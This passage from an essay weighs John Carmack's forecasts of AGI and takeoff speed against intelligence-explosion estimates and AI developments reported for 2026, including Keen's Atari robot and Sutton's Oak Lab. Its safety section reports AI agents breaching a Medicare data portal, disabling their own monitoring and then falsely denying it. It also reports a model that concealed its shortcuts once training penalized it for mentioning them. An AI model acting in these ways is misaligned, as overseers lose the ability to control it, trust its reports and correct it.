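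Davidson thinks r for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He sees a 10 to 40% chance of a large explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. He calls the work a rough research note. His case relies partly on his judgment, after talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 seems implausible, which is reasonable evidence but not a measurement.

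Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI labs can substitute compute and researchers for each other. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and GPU rental prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If labs can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have shifted their spending toward compute, and the size of the shift shows how easily they can do so.

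They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If it is above one, labor can stand in for compute and there is no ceiling. Their basic model gives 2.58. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which have become far more expensive. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

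So the same data support either no ceiling or no speed-up at all, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also thin, because Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments is constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

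Davidson has a separate objection to the second model. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so large experiments became scarcer over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is evidence against a hard limit, but it isn't decisive. Labs were also hiring quickly, with OpenAI's staff growing about 2.3-fold a year, and the extra people may have made up for the scarcer experiments.

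### Estimates and evidence in 2026

The newest estimate of whether the loop can sustain itself, from October 2026, is close to even. Tadepalli objects to earlier models because they treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead requires both that AI become capable of a growing share of research tasks and that each unit of compute yield more work on the tasks AI can already do.

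To estimate the first kind, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, of the task length (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The resulting return is 3.45 for capability, well above one, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above one. Both returns exceed one in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute between Davidson and his critics.

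A return of 1.07 would produce a weak explosion at first. In the simplest case described earlier, the tenth doubling of efficiency would take about two-thirds as long as the first. Progress would keep accelerating, but people would have plenty of time to notice.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over a ten-point gain, productivity would grow 2.4 times at 9% and 4 times at 15%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and find ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

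AI is therefore already speeding up AI research, though not yet enough to keep the acceleration going without more people or chips. This is awkward for Byrnes, who expected LLMs to remain in the same category as search engines and programming tools, and for Carmack, who in 2022 dismissed the predecessors of the systems doing this work as "not a being". However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become very good at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at other work, in which case the rest of the economy would change more slowly.

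Even forecasters who take an intelligence explosion seriously mostly expect something slower than the overnight event Carmack rejected. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at only about 20%. Such a takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

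## Has AI developed through a toddler stage?

AI has not developed through a toddler stage so far. Carmack expected researchers to build a weak, creature-like learner first and then teach it until it reached expert level. The AI systems of 2026 have expert ability in mathematics and programming, but none of them began as anything like his toddler.

Language models did start out weaker. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high school student. But OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a new and much larger network, not by teaching GPT-2. Carmack's toddler is a single system that keeps learning while people teach it.

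### Hard problems and easy ones

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A few weeks later, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding problem about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) describes hobbyists using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years.

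Leading models still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The test used only questions that some model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

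Physical and open-ended work is harder for AI models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best one failed 39 of 100 attempts. In a review of the year's evidence, the podcaster Rob Wiblin points to experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

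The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, noting that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Carmack was in effect predicting that AGI would develop a toddler's abilities before an adult's.

Carmack expected AI to achieve a great deal before AGI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that AI was already superhuman at any narrow task with a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong an answer is so that training can reduce the error. He thought narrow AI would create "probably trillions of dollars of value". He also expected an imitation AGI that would be "all smoke and mirrors" and still enormously useful. He compared it to *Doom*, a game that looked three-dimensional but relied on tricks, such as never placing one room above another. He thought work like a strategy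 meeting, which is "too murky to have a crisp loss function", would need real AGI.

The achievements of 2026 fit that distinction fairly well. A computer can check a formal proof or compare a rebuilt game with the original. But Carmack pictured narrow AI as "bespoke specialized systems", one for each job, and a language model that both proves theorems and writes software doesn't fit that description. An essay that Willison (2026) excerpted in January argues that AGI has already arrived, because earlier landmark systems each served one purpose and language models turned out to be general. Carmack also told Fridman that "very few things" can't be reduced to narrow AI. If so, narrow AI could transform most of the economy before his AGI exists, and whether a system counts as AGI would matter little for predicting how fast the world will change.

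### Learning that stops

By Carmack's standard, the main thing language models lack is continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. The model can still pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game within a conversation, and an agent can keep notes and reread them, but neither changes the weights.

Developers can't simply leave training switched on. New training changes the weights that store what a network learned earlier, so it may lose that learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It may also gradually lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish two kinds of image, then repeated this with new pairs in a long series of tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about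 the level of a much simpler linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values, so that the network always has some fresh ones.

In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, Sutton said that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that the ideas behind this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The image experiment showed only that a network could keep learning new tasks, not that it could remember old ones, and it used networks far smaller than today's language models.

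*The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025) describes Sutton's larger plan. Each weight would have its own step size, which sets how much a single correction can change it, and the system would learn the step sizes too. In principle, weights that hold settled knowledge could then change very little while others adapt quickly.

Language models also need far more text than children do. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, which is why the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limited training data to that amount. The ratio of about 100,000 to one overstates the difference in learning ability, because a child also sees and touches things, and no child learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Still, a gap that large suggests that people have a way of learning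 that language models lack, and Carmack is trying to find it.

### Keen's Atari robot

Carmack presented the progress of his company, Keen Technologies, in May 2025 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. Keen then had six researchers, including Sutton and Carmack. One slide in Keen's *Research Directions* reads "Not LLMs", on the grounds that these models "can know everything without learning anything". Another lists missteps, such as putting off larger experiments for too long. Carmack had planned to have his AI learn from television as well as games, like the toddler with a favorite show, but had since decided that "video can wait".

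Carmack showed a robot that plays Atari games. A camera watches the screen, and a laptop with a single 16-gigabyte GPU trains the network while the game is running. The network picks an action every fourth frame, or about 15 times a second, and three motors push a real joystick. Keen also built a version that sends the signals straight to the joystick port.

AI had reached high scores on most Atari games years earlier, but in simulations that pause until the program chooses an action. Carmack's game keeps running whether or not the program has chosen one. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes the project as a challenge to researchers who have grown too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations.

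This partly reversed his earlier view. In 2022 Carmack called working in real time with physical objects "an enormous handicap" and said he would almost write off anyone who made a robot body central to reaching AGI. In his slides he calls the robot "kind of a stunt" that provided "contact with reality", so he may still think that AGI doesn't need a body.

The robot learned to play decently in a few hours, and Carmack thought human-level scores looked feasible. The network worked well despite distorted camera images. The total delay between seeing and acting was close to a human's, but some of the agents that had performed best in simulation did badly once Keen added a delay. These agents learn to predict what each action will do, and with a delay the picture on the screen reflects an earlier action. Motors and joysticks wore out, but Carmack was surprised that the trickiest part was reading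 the score.

He spent much of the talk on what remained unsolved:

- Learning games one after another is much harder than learning them in parallel, because the system has to keep its old skills without being told which game it is playing.
- Experience with other games should help with a new one, yet DeepMind's Gato, a single model trained on many tasks, learned a new game better from scratch than by building on what it knew.
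- People often ignore the score until a game ends, whereas AI agents rely on frequent rewards.

Carmack sketched a benchmark for learning tasks in sequence. A system would cycle through eight games three times, playing each game for 400,000 frames per round. At 60 frames a second, that is just under two hours per game per round and about 44 hours in total. Only the last round would count, so a system that forgot the first game while learning the eighth would score poorly.

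By Carmack's own account, AI was still some way from the toddler stage in 2025. A toddler remembers yesterday's game and plays without being given a score. In 2022, Carmack objected that Gato relied on a hand-coded reward for each game and had no desire of its own to spend a summer afternoon playing Atari. Keen's robot has the same limitation. In his notes for the talk, which Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* quotes, he suggested that anyone expecting AGI in a robot body soon should ask a dancing humanoid to learn an obscure video game with a joystick.

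### Sutton's departure

On July 13, 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. Constantin reports that Sutton praised Carmack and the company, and said that he and Javed wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Keen lost two of the six researchers it had listed a year earlier. Nothing suggests that they disagreed with Keen about the goal, since BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes Oak Lab's aim as intelligence that comes from experience instead of large data sets, which is also Keen's aim.

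Their hardware targets are very different, though. Oak Lab wants a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The illustrative 4,000-GPU machine would use more than 20 kilowatts for each of its 128 copies, over a thousand times as much. If Oak Lab succeeded early, Carmack's former partner would have disproved the first step of Carmack's case against a fast takeoff. But Oak Lab has not yet shown that it can reach 20 watts.

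Some of Sutton's criticism of current AI now looks wrong. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Four months later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. They found the proof a day before anyone had put it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so the discovery didn't depend on Lean's checker.

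### Wrong path or unbuilt machine?

Critics can fairly say that Carmack described the wrong path. He expected general ability to come from a new learning algorithm and a system taught like a child, but so far the main approach has been to train language models on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks with checkable answers. Anyone who followed his advice to watch for a toddler-like AI would have missed the most important developments in AI since 2022.

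Carmack could answer that he was forecasting a different kind of machine, which nobody has built, and that he gave it only a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. Some prominent researchers shared his doubts about language models well after the podcast. Fortune (2025) reports that Sutton had called them a "dead end" and that Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thought AGI was a decade away, but both spoke before the proofs of 2026.

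Carmack's odds for 2030 can't be judged yet, but his order of events could be proved wrong sooner. He expected the toddler to come first and then be schooled into a universal remote worker. He will have been wrong if language-model agents become universal remote workers before a toddler-level learner exists. That matters more to the takeoff debate than whether the agents count as beings, because AI can speed up AI research either way.

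Carmack doesn't appear to have given a new date for AGI since 2023, or to have publicly discussed takeoff speed since the podcast. He has since described today's AI mainly as a tool. In an April 2025 post that Willison reproduced, he compared AI to power tools and wrote that it would let the best game developers "reach even greater heights". D Magazine headlined a November 2025 interview *John Carmack Predicts AI Won't Change the World as Much as People Think*. An editor may have written that headline, and expecting AI to have modest effects isn't the same as predicting a slow takeoff.

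### When to start on safety

At 4:34 on the podcast, Carmack argued that because he expected no fast takeoff, debates about AI ethics and safety could wait until the toddler-level AI existed, "when we know the shape of what we're debating". He acknowledged that others wanted to start early because societies are slow to agree, and said "maybe that's true", but he wouldn't put his own money into it.

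This advice assumes that the toddler will arrive before anything dangerous does, which has already proved wrong. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. None of these agents is a lifelong learner of the kind Carmack had in mind.

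People who discussed the podcast online raised a different objection, that Carmack was too confident about how easy safety would be once AGI had taken shape. One commenter argued that engineers have only made narrow systems safe, so they have never had to give a general system exactly the goal they intended. Carmack would probably reply that engineers learn by building, and that a toddler-level AGI would be weak enough to learn on safely. That is reasonable if the system stays weak while they work on it, but less reassuring if Byrnes is right that a brain-like learner could go from first impressive results to superintelligence within two years.

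Carmack's best answer is that knowing the shape of a system helps in making it safe. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something to monitor, and few people planned for that before such models existed. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that mistakenly penalized a model for what it wrote about taking shortcuts. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This pitfall would have been hard to discover without a real model to train.

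Another commenter went further and said that if Carmack succeeded in raising a childlike AGI in virtual reality, safety researchers should discard most of their earlier work and study how to raise such systems safely. Some of that work probably would be obsolete. Developers now test a model before release and can expect people to use the same weights that were tested, whereas a continual learner could pass every test and then change within days. Carmack's plan to roll the system back to a saved copy would help, provided someone noticed the change in time.
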